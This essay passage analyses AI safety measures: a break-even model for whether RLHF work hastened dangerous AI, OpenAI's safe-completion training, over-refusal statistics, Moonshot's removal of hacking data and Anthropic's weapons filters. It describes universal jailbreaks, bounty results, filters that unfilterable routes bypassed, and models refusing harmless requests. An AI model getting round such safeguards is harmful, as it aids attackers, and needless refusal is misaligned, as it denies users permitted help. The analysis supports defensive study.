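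Christiano had more sympathy for the view that safety researchers should not build more capable models sooner in order to study their dangers. Doing so increases capabilities deliberately and by a larger amount, and the researchers could often wait until someone else has built the model. But if they refused to do any safety work with commercial value, nobody would do that work at all.

### A break-even calculation

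Christiano complained that people who worried about capability externalities had not produced reasonable rough calculations. Such a calculation needs an exchange rate between time and safety. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) provides one by putting a value on a month of safety research. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built the model to study rules for slowing down AI companies, and the paper does not mention RLHF.

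The model follows one company through a *takeoff period*. This begins when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control. The company divides its computing power between customers, capability research and safety research, and safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S. The *hazard* is the rate per month at which catastrophe strikes if it has not struck already:

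hazard = (danger of running the current model + danger of advancing to a stronger one) × e^(−S)

A month of safety research at the company's usual level, 5% of its computing power, adds 0.086 to S. This multiplies all later hazard by e^(−0.086), reducing it by about 8.3%.

Nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. Gan inferred a rate from judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group's example has an 18-month takeoff at full speed with a 75% chance of catastrophe, and assumes that outside assessors and risk limits would cut this to 40%. If H is the total hazard over the period, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so 75% means an H of 1.386 and 40% means 0.511. Gan represented the assessors and limits as a year's pause at the start, with safety research continuing. The pause adds 0.018 of hazard, so the year's research has to reduce H from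 1.386 to 0.493, which requires a continuous rate of decline of 0.086 a month.

Now suppose that an alignment technique brings dangerous AI forward by d months and also cuts later hazard by a fraction r. The world loses d months of safety research, so the later hazard becomes (1 − r) × e^(0.086d) times what it was. The technique breaks even when this equals 1:

r = 1 − e^(−0.086d)

A week is 0.23 months, so a technique that brings dangerous AI a week closer must cut later hazard by 2.0%, and one that brings it four weeks closer must cut it by 7.6%. The table gives the cut required for each of the estimates by Christiano and Habryka, and how that changes if safety research is less or more productive than Gan's figure.

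| Time lost | Whose estimate, and of what | Cut needed at a quarter of Gan's figure | At Gan's figure | At three times Gan's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | Christiano, for his own work ("a few days") | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| 1 week | Christiano, ChatGPT's release, low end | 0.5% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| 4 weeks | Christiano, ChatGPT's release, high end | 2.0% | 7.6% | 21% |
| 8 weeks | Habryka, ChatGPT's release, low end | 3.9% | 15% | 38% |
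| 16 weeks | Habryka, ChatGPT's release, high end | 7.6% | 27% | 61% |

Any cut in later hazard from starting early on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has to be measured against a world where somebody else develops the technique later. As an example with invented numbers, suppose an early start has a one in ten chance of leading to methods that cut later hazard by a quarter, and otherwise achieves nothing. The average cut is then 2.5%, which in this example would offset the added hazard from dangerous AI arriving one week sooner, but not four weeks sooner.

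If RLHF research brought dangerous AI forward by only a few days, as Christiano estimated, then reducing later hazard by less than 1% would be enough to make up for it. The research could do that by slightly improving the chances that some later method works. If Habryka is right that it brought dangerous AI forward by at least four to eight weeks, the reduction would have to be at least 8% to 15%, and RLHF would have to be a substantial part of whatever prevents a catastrophe. So anyone who thinks the whole approach will fail on very capable systems should count even a few days as a loss. Christiano accepted this, saying that most of the benefits he claimed would not be real if the approach were impractical.

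### How the answer changes with the assumptions

The quarter column probably favours alignment work less than it seems to. A lost week matters less when safety research achieves little, but RLHF is itself a product of safety research, so someone who doubts that a month of research does much good should probably also doubt that RLHF did.

Research may also become more productive as models improve. Gan tests a version in which productivity triples over the takeoff period, and cites Amodei's argument that today's models already make safety research far more productive than it was a few years ago. The effect on the break-even point depends on which weeks are lost. If safety research in early 2023 was a third as productive as Gan's figure, the break-even point is 0.7% for one week lost then and 2.6% for four. This reflects Christiano's point that most useful safety work will happen close to the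 time when AI becomes dangerous. But if the money that ChatGPT attracted also shortens the later period, when the strongest models are available for study, the lost weeks are the most valuable ones and the right-hand column is the closer estimate.

What researchers learn from today's systems may protect less well against much stronger ones, though the basic model assumes it protects equally well. If half of that knowledge is useless by the end of the takeoff period, the loss from missing a week at the start is about 1.3% instead of 2.0%, and the loss from missing four weeks is about 5%. Most of the danger comes late in the period, when the least early knowledge still applies.

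Extra time can also add risk, because a dangerous model that is already running stays dangerous while researchers work. This added risk hardly matters at the start of the takeoff period. In Gan's main scenario, it outweighs the benefit of more research from about month 16 of the 18, since the current model is by then very dangerous and little hazard remains that new knowledge could reduce. A technique that saved a week at that stage would lower risk even if it did nothing else. This does not justify speeding up AI in 2023, when chatbots could not take control from anyone.

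The model also partly supports the overhang argument. Computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the company catches up afterwards. A year's pause at the start delays the end of the takeoff period by only 5.2 months. If early speed-ups shrink in the same proportion, a week gained in 2023 brings the end forward by about three days, and the break-even cut falls from 2.0% to 0.9%. But this assumes that computing power grows at the same rate whatever happens. Habryka complained that ChatGPT increased investment, which pays for computing power, so the full discount probably does not apply to the release, though it fits the research better.

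Gan's figures start from a 75% chance of catastrophe, which many people think is far too high. A lower starting chance does not change the break-even percentages if a pause still cuts hazard in the same proportion, but lost time then adds fewer percentage points of risk. Losing four weeks raises a 75% chance of catastrophe to 77.7%, a 25% chance to 26.8% and a 5% chance to 5.4%. The model covers only loss of control, not deliberate misuse, so it excludes any harm from RLHF making systems easier to misuse and any benefit from RLHF making them refuse.

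In the first paper's model, safety research can be worth doing even if it also improves capability. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), a companion paper, treats the two kinds of research as hard to tell apart and notes that genuine safety research can advance capability. The first paper includes a version of the model in which a fifth of the computing power spent on safety advances capability. In that version, a year's pause that moves capability researchers' computing power to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe by 49 percentage points, compared with 55 without the side effect, so a fairly large side effect removes about a ninth of the benefit. This favours Christiano's position over a rule against all useful work, although the result assumes a pause and there was none in 2023.

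Counting weeks also leaves out Habryka's main worry, that ChatGPT would bring more companies into the race. He thought Google and Microsoft were less careful than the existing AI laboratories, and expected regulation to be harder once both were committed. Another participant thought regulation might become easier, since large companies often welcome rules that burden their smaller competitors. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race in which each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger its speed creates. In the model, three competing companies finish the takeoff period in 18 months, compared with 69 under a common rule. Adding companies makes each one race harder if the total danger at a given level of research stays the same. If each new company adds its own danger instead, the companies may put less into capability research,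 but total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculated. If ChatGPT did draw in serious new competitors, its release needed to reduce hazard by more than the table shows to offset the added risk. Most of the risk from those new competitors would be due to the decision to release ChatGPT, since Anthropic had built a similar assistant without starting a race.

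## Refusal training: OpenAI's safe completions and Moonshot's removal of hacking data

The break-even figures for RLHF leave out misuse, which refusal training is meant to reduce. A language model whose training data covers explosives will explain them to anyone who asks, unless its developer trains it not to.

Basic refusal training has two stages. First, developers pair requests with the answers they want, and the model learns to imitate those answers. For example, they pair a request for a methamphetamine recipe with an apology and a refusal. The second stage is reinforcement learning, as in RLHF. The model writes its own answers to further requests, and a grader rewards it for declining the ones it should. This stage also has to include harmless requests and reward the model for answering them, or the model would learn to decline everything.

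OpenAI's later models also learn the rules behind the refusals. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this for o1 and o3, which reason in writing before they answer. Researchers gave a model each request with the relevant policy and told it to consult the policy before answering. A second model removed the unsafe answers. The researchers then trained the first model on the remaining reasoning and answers, with the policy deleted from the request, so that the model had to learn to recall the policy.

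### What companies train models to refuse

Companies have several reasons to train refusals, and most have little to do with preventing catastrophe. A chatbot that writes racist jokes embarrasses the company that sells it, and one that reveals a stranger's address may break privacy law. Chinese companies also have to obey censorship rules. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found that one of Moonshot's earlier models was highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, presumably because of these rules.

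Other safety training protects users from ordinary harm, sometimes by means other than refusal. For an October 2025 update to ChatGPT, OpenAI worked with more than 170 mental health experts on responses to people in distress. The update reduced responses that fell short of OpenAI's standard by 65% to 80%.

Withholding help with weapons that could kill a great many people is the purpose that bears most directly on catastrophic risk. OpenAI's published categories give a rough idea of how much safety training concerns such weapons. Yuan and colleagues sorted about 9,000 safety-related requests from ChatGPT users:

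| Category | Share of requests | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Illicit | 67% | Crime of all kinds, including cybercrime and biological or chemical weapons |
| Hate | 14% | Hateful or harassing material |
| Sensitive information | 10% | Leaks of personal data, political influence, defamation |
| Erotic | 9% | Harmful sexual content |

These requests touch on a policy, and many deserve a full answer. About a third have nothing to do with mass-casualty weapons. The illicit category groups such weapons with all other crimes. In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to steal a pair of earbuds while paying for gum. Far more people probably ask about petty crime than about nerve gas, so requests about weapons are likely a small share.

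A small share of requests could still account for most of the effect on risk, since one attack with a pathogen could do more damage than any amount of shoplifting. But if a model became much more willing to help with pathogens, its average safety score over a sample like this would barely change.

### Why flat refusals failed

By 2025 OpenAI had found that refusals depended too much on wording. Yuan and colleagues asked o3 for the electrical details of a circuit to ignite a small pyrotechnic charge from a distance, which could be used for a firework display or a bomb. The model answered in full and recommended components when the request was worded as an engineering problem, but refused when the same request began by asking how to light the charge. Refusal training had taught o3 to either answer in full or refuse, depending on its guess about the user's purpose.

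Requests like this are called *dual-use* because they could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. Yuan and colleagues say most high-risk biology questions are dual-use. A company that relies on flat refusals can decline every virology question, which makes its product useless to virologists, or answer the questions that look innocent and sometimes help an attacker.

For GPT-5, OpenAI changed its refusal training to focus on what the answer contains instead of what the user seems to want. The model learns to answer harmless requests in full. If it can safely help only in part, it gives a *safe completion*, which offers general guidance but leaves out the operational detail. If it cannot safely help at all, it declines, explains why and suggests an alternative.

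OpenAI also rewrote its policy on crime. The model used to refuse if the user seemed to want advice or instructions for wrongdoing. The new policy is based on whether the answer would make the wrongdoing materially easier. The model may now give an overview of how car thieves work, but it should still refuse a user who says they plan to blow up a building.

### What OpenAI rewarded instead

In the reinforcement learning stage, one grader gives each answer a safety score, s, and another gives it a helpfulness score, h. Both run from 0 to 1, and the reward is their product:

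reward = h × s

In a made-up example, a full answer to a dual-use question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a curt refusal scores 0.1 and 1, and general guidance scores 0.6 and 1. Multiplying each pair gives rewards of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.6, so the model learns to give general guidance.

The formula gives no reward to a clearly dangerous answer, however helpful, or to a refusal that offers no help, so it scores the two equally. OpenAI addresses this by counting a clear explanation or a safe alternative as help.

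Yuan and colleagues say the aim is to be as helpful as possible while strictly obeying the safety policy. The formula is slightly less strict, because a minor violation only partly reduces the safety score. A borderline answer with 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.7 for safety scores 0.63 overall, while a perfectly safe answer with 0.6 for helpfulness scores 0.6.

To measure the effect, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusals and one with safe completions, and kept the rest of the training the same. Human reviewers then compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 requests related to illicit behaviour, using their own judgement without seeing OpenAI's policy. They also compared two released models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking.

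| Reviewers' judgement | Refusal training | Safe completions |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair: answer is safe | 87% | 90% |
| Controlled pair: answer is the more helpful | 30% | 53% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answer is safe | 85% | 90% |
| o3 and GPT-5 Thinking: answer is the more helpful | 32% | 56% |

The controlled pair is better evidence of the training's effect, because GPT-5 also differs from o3 in architecture, training data and general ability. In that pair, the answers that reviewers rated clearly unsafe fell by a third, a bigger improvement than the three-point rise in safe answers suggests. An AI grader's marks for answers to all 9,000 requests showed that safety improved mainly on dual-use requests and changed little on plainly harmless or plainly malicious ones.

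### Whether safety or helpfulness drove the change

Helpfulness improved more than safety, including on biology, where a catastrophe is more plausible than in most of the other areas tested. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, but the one trained with safe completions scored about half a point higher for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 4. On this evidence, the new training gave biologists a better product without making the model less likely to answer unsafely about biology.

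The scoring explains part of the gain in helpfulness. A bare refusal gets 1, a refusal with some safety advice gets 2, and a useful alternative gets 3. On malicious requests, the average rose by more than a point because the model replaced bare refusals with warnings, alternatives and whatever information the policy allowed. These responses are more pleasant for the user but prevent no more attacks than bare refusals would.

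The best sign that safe completions reduced biological risk is that the remaining unsafe answers became less harmful. The AI grader rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers on biological risk as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. But this comparison uses the released models, so some of the improvement may have come from changes other than safe completions.

In *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, a shorter account for the public, OpenAI points out that a model can be safe by refusing everything, and says the challenge is to improve safety and helpfulness together. There is a decent argument that safe completions reduced risk by more than the experiment shows. The experiment compares them with the old refusals, but customers disliked those, and OpenAI might have loosened them if it had found nothing better. Compared with looser refusals, safe completions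 could have prevented a good deal of dangerous help.

Later tests raise doubts about whether general guidance is safe. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026) built 115 sets of prompts for *OpenSafeIntent*, each posing the same task in harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions. High-level answers to the ambiguous versions were often unsafe even without step-by-step instructions, because they could still reveal how something works or where it is weak. Answers were much safer when the model turned the request into a safer task and then helped with that in detail.

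Uppaal and colleagues counted a model as consistent only if it stayed safe on all three versions of a task. Models were least consistent on privacy and hazardous substances (including poisons and biological agents), two of the seven areas of harm. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had the best combined score for safety and helpfulness of the 20 models ranked, at only 0.56 out of 1. Part of the shortfall is unavoidable because a third of the prompts are malicious and leave little room for safe help.

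Safe completion also seems to carry over poorly to images. *DUAL-Bench* (2025) reports that the GPT-5 models gave safe completions 7.9% of the time on average when requests combined pictures and text, though this was the highest rate of any model family tested.

### Over-refusal

A model *over-refuses* when it declines a harmless request. Researchers measure this with requests that sound dangerous but are not, and the usual collections are called XSTest and OR-Bench. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, define two rates:

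over-refusal rate = P(refusal | harmless request)

harmful compliance rate = P(unsafe answer | harmful request)

They measured both in 21 models with public weights. Four of the results on OR-Bench show how widely the models varied:

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

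Across all 21 models, there was almost no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless requests and how often it answered harmful ones. Particular words seem to trigger many over-refusals. For example, Llama-3-8B refused to respond to a user who wrote about being proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

Most of these models are small and fairly old, and many of the prompts concern hate speech and other offensive material, so the results may not hold for prompts about weapons. The correlation is also across different models, so it does not show that a company could make a given model refuse less often without making it less safe. But Qwen-2.5-7B did well on both measures, so a model can have low rates of both.

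Over-refusal is a bigger problem for customers when the model is an agent, which carries out long tasks with software tools. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a test of such agents, reports that Claude Opus 4.6 did something unsafe in 4% of cases but had an over-refusal rate of 17%. A customer whose agent refuses one harmless job in six has a good reason to try a competitor, while customers never notice the attacks that correct refusals prevent. So companies have a steady commercial reason to reduce over-refusal, whatever they think about catastrophic risk.

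*BLINDSPOT* also shows that refusals are unreliable when a user can keep trying, which matters because an attacker may need only one success. The failure rate rose from 3% with one attempt to 8% with five for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 23% to 42% for the much older GPT-4o.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: removing the ability instead

If a model's weights are public, other people can undo its trained refusals, and the developer cannot recall downloaded copies. The developer also cannot rely on a separate filter to block dangerous requests, as a company that runs its model on its own computers can. The Chinese company Moonshot AI took cyberattack material out of the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, announced in October 2026, so that the model would be worse at hacking whether or not it refused.

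Refusals had done little to limit the previous model, Kimi K3. British and American government institutes jointly evaluated K3 and found that its safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop *exploits*, programs that take advantage of a flaw in other software (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more training after the initial stage, including reinforcement learning on hundreds of kinds of task. The extra training made the model steadily better at hacking. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security-related text in the general training data and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the public release, the company removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

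Moonshot then measured the difference with its own test, in which a model has to write a working exploit for a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel. The model receives the source code, a short hint and the compiled program. It has three attempts, and succeeds only if it can run code of its choice on the target. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

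| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Removing the hacking data lowered K3.1 Pro's score by 9.5 percentage points, about a sixth of the 57 points that the full training would have added to K3. The failure rate doubled, from 9.5% to 19%. Both versions of K3.1 Pro score near the top of this test, so a harder one might separate them more. The choice of test made a large difference for K3, which solved a third of Moonshot's tasks but never managed to run code of its choice in 41 tasks when UK AISI / CAISI tested it on flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine.

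Even with security material removed from its training data, K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher than K3. Either Moonshot's removal missed a lot, or general training in coding also teaches hacking. The second explanation is very plausible, because finding a flaw and working out how to trigger it takes much the same skill as debugging. If that explanation is right, developers cannot remove much more of the hacking ability without making the model a worse programmer, and programming is a large part of what customers pay for.

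Moonshot's removal of hacking data seems to have done little commercial harm. The released model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The removal may also have helped the company's reputation. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) describes growing fears that autonomous AI could make hacking much worse, and Constantin notes that Moonshot was already under pressure from the White House, which had accused it of using banned chips.

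How much the removal reduced risk depends on what attackers could already get. The full version of K3.1 Pro would have been better at this kind of hacking than DeepSeek's open model, while the released version is slightly worse. This roughly fits Moonshot's stated principle that open models should not extend the limits of what AI can do in cyberattacks. The company also argues that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review. The principle is reasonable, but it lets open models become as dangerous as closed ones already are, so it does more to keep open models from introducing new hacking abilities than to limit the spread of existing ones.

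A cut of this size probably causes only a short delay. K3 came out in July, and 14 weeks later the full training had raised the score by 57 points. At that pace, gaining 9.5 points takes a little over two weeks. The true delay may be somewhat longer, since gains usually get harder near the top of a test.

In December the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a test of the released model. On three simulated computer networks, K3.1 Pro did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June. No open model had reached that level before. In July AISI had estimated that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking, and it thinks this gap has broadly held. So even after Moonshot removed hacking data, K3.1 Pro was no further behind closed models than open models usually are.

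## Content filters: Anthropic's classifiers against help with weapons

A company that keeps a model's weights to itself can add filters in addition to training the model to refuse. Companies use most such filters to catch abuse, sexual material and hate speech rather than anything related to weapons, and they apply them both to what people type and to what the model writes. Typically, people label many examples, a classifier learns from the labels, and the company blocks anything that scores above a chosen threshold.

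Ordinary moderation filters keep pornography away from children and make it harder to mass-produce abuse of particular people or groups. They also protect the company and its business customers, such as a bank that doesn't want its website chatbot to flirt with people. Some of the harm they prevent is grave, but it isn't mass death or loss of control over AI, so these filters make the product much more useful commercially and do almost nothing to reduce catastrophic risk.

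The same kind of software can check for help with weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out conversations about biology and another that uses more compute to examine them. Anthropic has published detailed tests of its own filters, which are meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

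### How the classifiers learn what to block

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not get. The list for chemical weapons allows explanations of high-school chemistry but prohibits help with acquiring restricted chemicals.

A language model without safety training then writes questions and answers for every category on the list. The researchers vary these by translating and rewording them, and add harmless questions from contractors. They train two classifiers on all of this. One reads the user's message, and the other reads the answer as the main model writes it and cuts it off if the estimated probability of harm gets too high. If a new danger turns up, the researchers can change the list and generate new examples without retraining the main model.

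The classifiers are mainly meant to stop *universal jailbreaks*, ways of prompting that get detailed answers to nearly all the forbidden questions in a field. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice would need one to build a weapon, because the work involves many steps and a novice cannot tell when an answer is wrong.

### What the first tests found

Anthropic's 2025 results come from two versions of the filter. The first was a prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it, of whom about 183 took an active part, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In an estimated 3,000 or more hours of attempts, nobody submitted a jailbreak that got all ten test questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude's website, so Anthropic could not have sold it.

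The second version was practical enough to use. Sharma and colleagues tested it against automatically assembled attacks aimed at chemical weapons information:

| Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked | 14% | 95% |
| Refusals of ordinary conversations | Baseline | 0.38 percentage points more |
| Computing cost of running the model | Baseline | 23.7% more |

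The rise in refusals was about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and it was larger for people asking about chemistry. The attacks were fixed in advance, whereas a real attacker would see what failed and try something else. When Anthropic put a guarded model online in February 2025 for anyone to attack, four of 339 participants got it to answer all eight questions within about a week, and one of them found a universal jailbreak.

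The filters still reduced harmful answers far more than refusal training did. On a sample of prompts from the invited testers, a model with no safety training gave a harmful answer about 16% of the time. Refusal training lowered this to 14%, and the prototype's two classifiers lowered it to 0.5%.

Sharma and colleagues relate such results to real weapons by imagining a project with many steps. Their most successful tester got detailed answers to six of ten questions, so they give an attacker a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. An attacker who needs detailed answers at ten steps in a row would then have a 0.6% chance (0.6 to the power of 10) of getting them all. This assumes that the steps are independent, but a universal jailbreak would unlock all of them together. It also assumes that the attacker needs help with every step, whereas someone who needs help with only two has a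 36% chance.

The second assumption is more doubtful. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that an attacker might face only one or a few bottlenecks and might get past them with a single conversation. If so, a filter could block every universal jailbreak and still miss the conversation that gave the attacker the help they needed.

### A much cheaper filter

By the end of 2025 Anthropic had a new design in which a check that uses very little compute examines the main model's internal computations as it answers, and sends about 5.5% of the traffic to a separate classifier for a closer look. Cunningham and colleagues compare four systems. They count an attack as a serious failure of the filter if it got more than five of eight questions answered in at least half the usual detail.

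| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Serious failures found | Failures per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system, separate input and output filters | 100 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One filter that reads question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small filter first, larger one if needed | 27.8 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with the internal check | 3.5 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

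If the older system added roughly a quarter to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 test, the final one adds less than 1%. The evidence that the final system is harder to beat is weaker, because it rests on a single failure in about 198,000 attempts. At the older system's failure rate, testers would have found 3.7 failures on average, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The questions and payments also varied between stages of testing. So the new design clearly improved the product and probably improved safety.

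Some of the attacks that worked also made the model less useful to the attacker. On a test of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, but 49% under one attack and 32% under another. Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that damage the model's abilities less. They also acknowledge that experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the third system in the table, using automated tools and much effort.

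Automated attacks have since become much stronger. In October 2026 Anthropic reported that its own automated system had matched or beaten the best human entry on all 24 combinations of eight questions and three generations of its biological weapons filters. The system took one or two days, while the bounty programs for human attackers had run for weeks or months. This helps Anthropic find weaknesses before attackers do. But attackers may have capable AI models too, so thousands of hours of failed human attempts are weaker evidence of the filters' strength than they seemed in 2025.

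### How the scaling policy brought the filters in

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy ties a model's safeguards to what it can do. In 2025 the policy required stricter protections if a model had reached certain capability thresholds or the company could not yet show that it was far enough below them. Training Claude to refuse dangerous requests had been enough under the ordinary standard. The stricter standard, called ASL-3, required better defences against misuse and against theft of the model's weights.

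Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. *Activating ASL3 Protections* says the company adopted the protections as a precaution because it did not yet know whether Opus 4 needed them. It had concluded that the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not. The filters were Anthropic's main way of meeting the standard's requirements on misuse. The company aimed them at long, step-by-step help with weapons, not at jailbreaks that work on only some questions or at single facts anyone can look up, such as the formula for sarin. Some approved users got access without the filters.

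Anthropic writes these requirements itself, so it can also change them. In the same month, it amended the policy so that the ASL-3 security standard no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. By 2026 it was promising to keep its filters at least as robust as the first constitutional classifiers, while warning that it could not guarantee how well they would work against future attackers. This is probably the most an honest company could promise, but it commits Anthropic to an amount of effort without setting a limit on risk.

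### The August 2026 risk report

Anthropic's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, treats known chemical and biological weapons separately from novel ones that could do far more damage than COVID-19. It rates neither risk above "low", according to ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Mowshowitz summarizes its verdict on biology as "low, but not negligible".

The low rating for known weapons depends heavily on safeguards, including the filters. Anthropic had already treated Claude Mythos 5, one of its strongest models, as capable of helping people make these weapons, and thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

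For novel weapons, the rating depends more on a judgement that the models are not yet good enough. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic had changed the relevant threshold from AI that can "significantly help" attackers to AI that can replace scarce human experts. Its models may meet the old threshold but not the new one. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of a later model, objects that this kind of judgement may rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemical weapons.

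The report also disclosed that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test Claude's answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off the blocking and the logging, so nobody noticed. Anthropic had overlooked these platforms in its February report and now says its rating at the time should have been "low" instead of "very low".

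Anthropic then had a Claude model search everything the contractors had written. It flagged 1,197 conversations, nearly all from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the other 62 and found no clear misuse, though a handful could have served either a harmless or a harmful purpose. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, but now considers it more likely than before that similar gaps exist elsewhere.

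This is the closest available thing to an experiment without the filters. It is reassuring about the contractors but is weak evidence about the public. If none of 50,000 people attempted serious misuse, the true rate is at most about 1 in 17,000, with 95% confidence. At that rate, a service with 50 million users could still have about 3,000 such people. Contractors are also not a random sample of the public, and the models they used still had their refusal training.

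The gap also makes the jailbreak tests look incomplete, since even a filter that stops 95% of attacks has no effect on traffic that never passes through it. Mowshowitz suspects that someone who defeats the filters may well do so by finding an unfiltered route rather than by getting past a classifier. In a second incident, a few contractors got a key that let them use the powerful Mythos Preview model without biological filters for about two weeks.

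Nobody can say precisely how much risk there is for the filters to remove. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic puts the chance that a given group tries to make a novel weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that an attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon or accidentally releases it at 5% to 20% per decade. For ten such groups, multiplying these figures gives a risk of between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the range he reports. He thinks even the top of that range is too low. The high figure is 400 times the low one, so even a filter that halved the risk would change it by much less than the uncertainty in the estimate.

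Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to the broadcaster WDBO (2026), one request was for help making a virus more harmful. These cases show that people have sought the kind of help the filters are meant to block, but not that any of them could have finished a weapon.

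### What Anthropic pays for its filters

Anthropic has lost money and goodwill because of the filters, which is some evidence that it did not build them just to improve the product. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, the filters blocked so many biology questions that harmless research suffered. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company accepted this because misuse of biology could be catastrophic. Flagged questions go to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so customers still get an answer, but a weaker one.

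In August Anthropic cut Claude Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring areas such as virology and toxicology (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). If nearly all the lifted blocks had been stopping harmless work, the change improved the product and added little risk. Outsiders have no good way to check this, and companies have the same commercial reason to loosen their filters as to reduce over-refusal.

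### Filters as permission to release

Filters also let a company sell a model that it would otherwise have to hold back. This is a large commercial benefit, though it does not show up in the quality of the model's answers.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. In June 2026 Anthropic offered Fable 5, with strong safeguards, to the general public, and Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, only to a few trusted organisations. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set the cybersecurity filters to block many harmless requests so it could make the model's other abilities widely available.

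Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls on both models. Researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards against hacking, and in one case got it to show how to exploit a software flaw. Anthropic could not check users' nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts more ordinary programming. The Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* confirms that the government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added the safeguards.

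According to Anthropic, the new classifier removed very little danger, because every other model Anthropic tested, including older and weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If that is right, the classifier's main effect was to get two valuable products back on sale. The episode concerned hacking, but a filter against biological weapons can also allow a company to sell a model.

A simple formula shows when such a filter lowers risk. Let R be the risk from releasing the model with no filter, e the fraction of that risk the filter removes, and q the chance that the company would have released the model anyway. Suppose that holding the model back adds no risk, and that with the filter the company is certain to release. Then

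risk effect = qR − (1 − e)R

The filter reduces danger overall only if q, the chance that the model would otherwise have been released unfiltered, is greater than 1 − e, where e is the share of the risk that the filter removes. If the filter removes 95% of the risk, q must be above 5%, and if it removes half, q must be above 50%. A filter that blocks 95% of attacks in a test may remove less than 95% of the risk, because a determined attacker can try many times.

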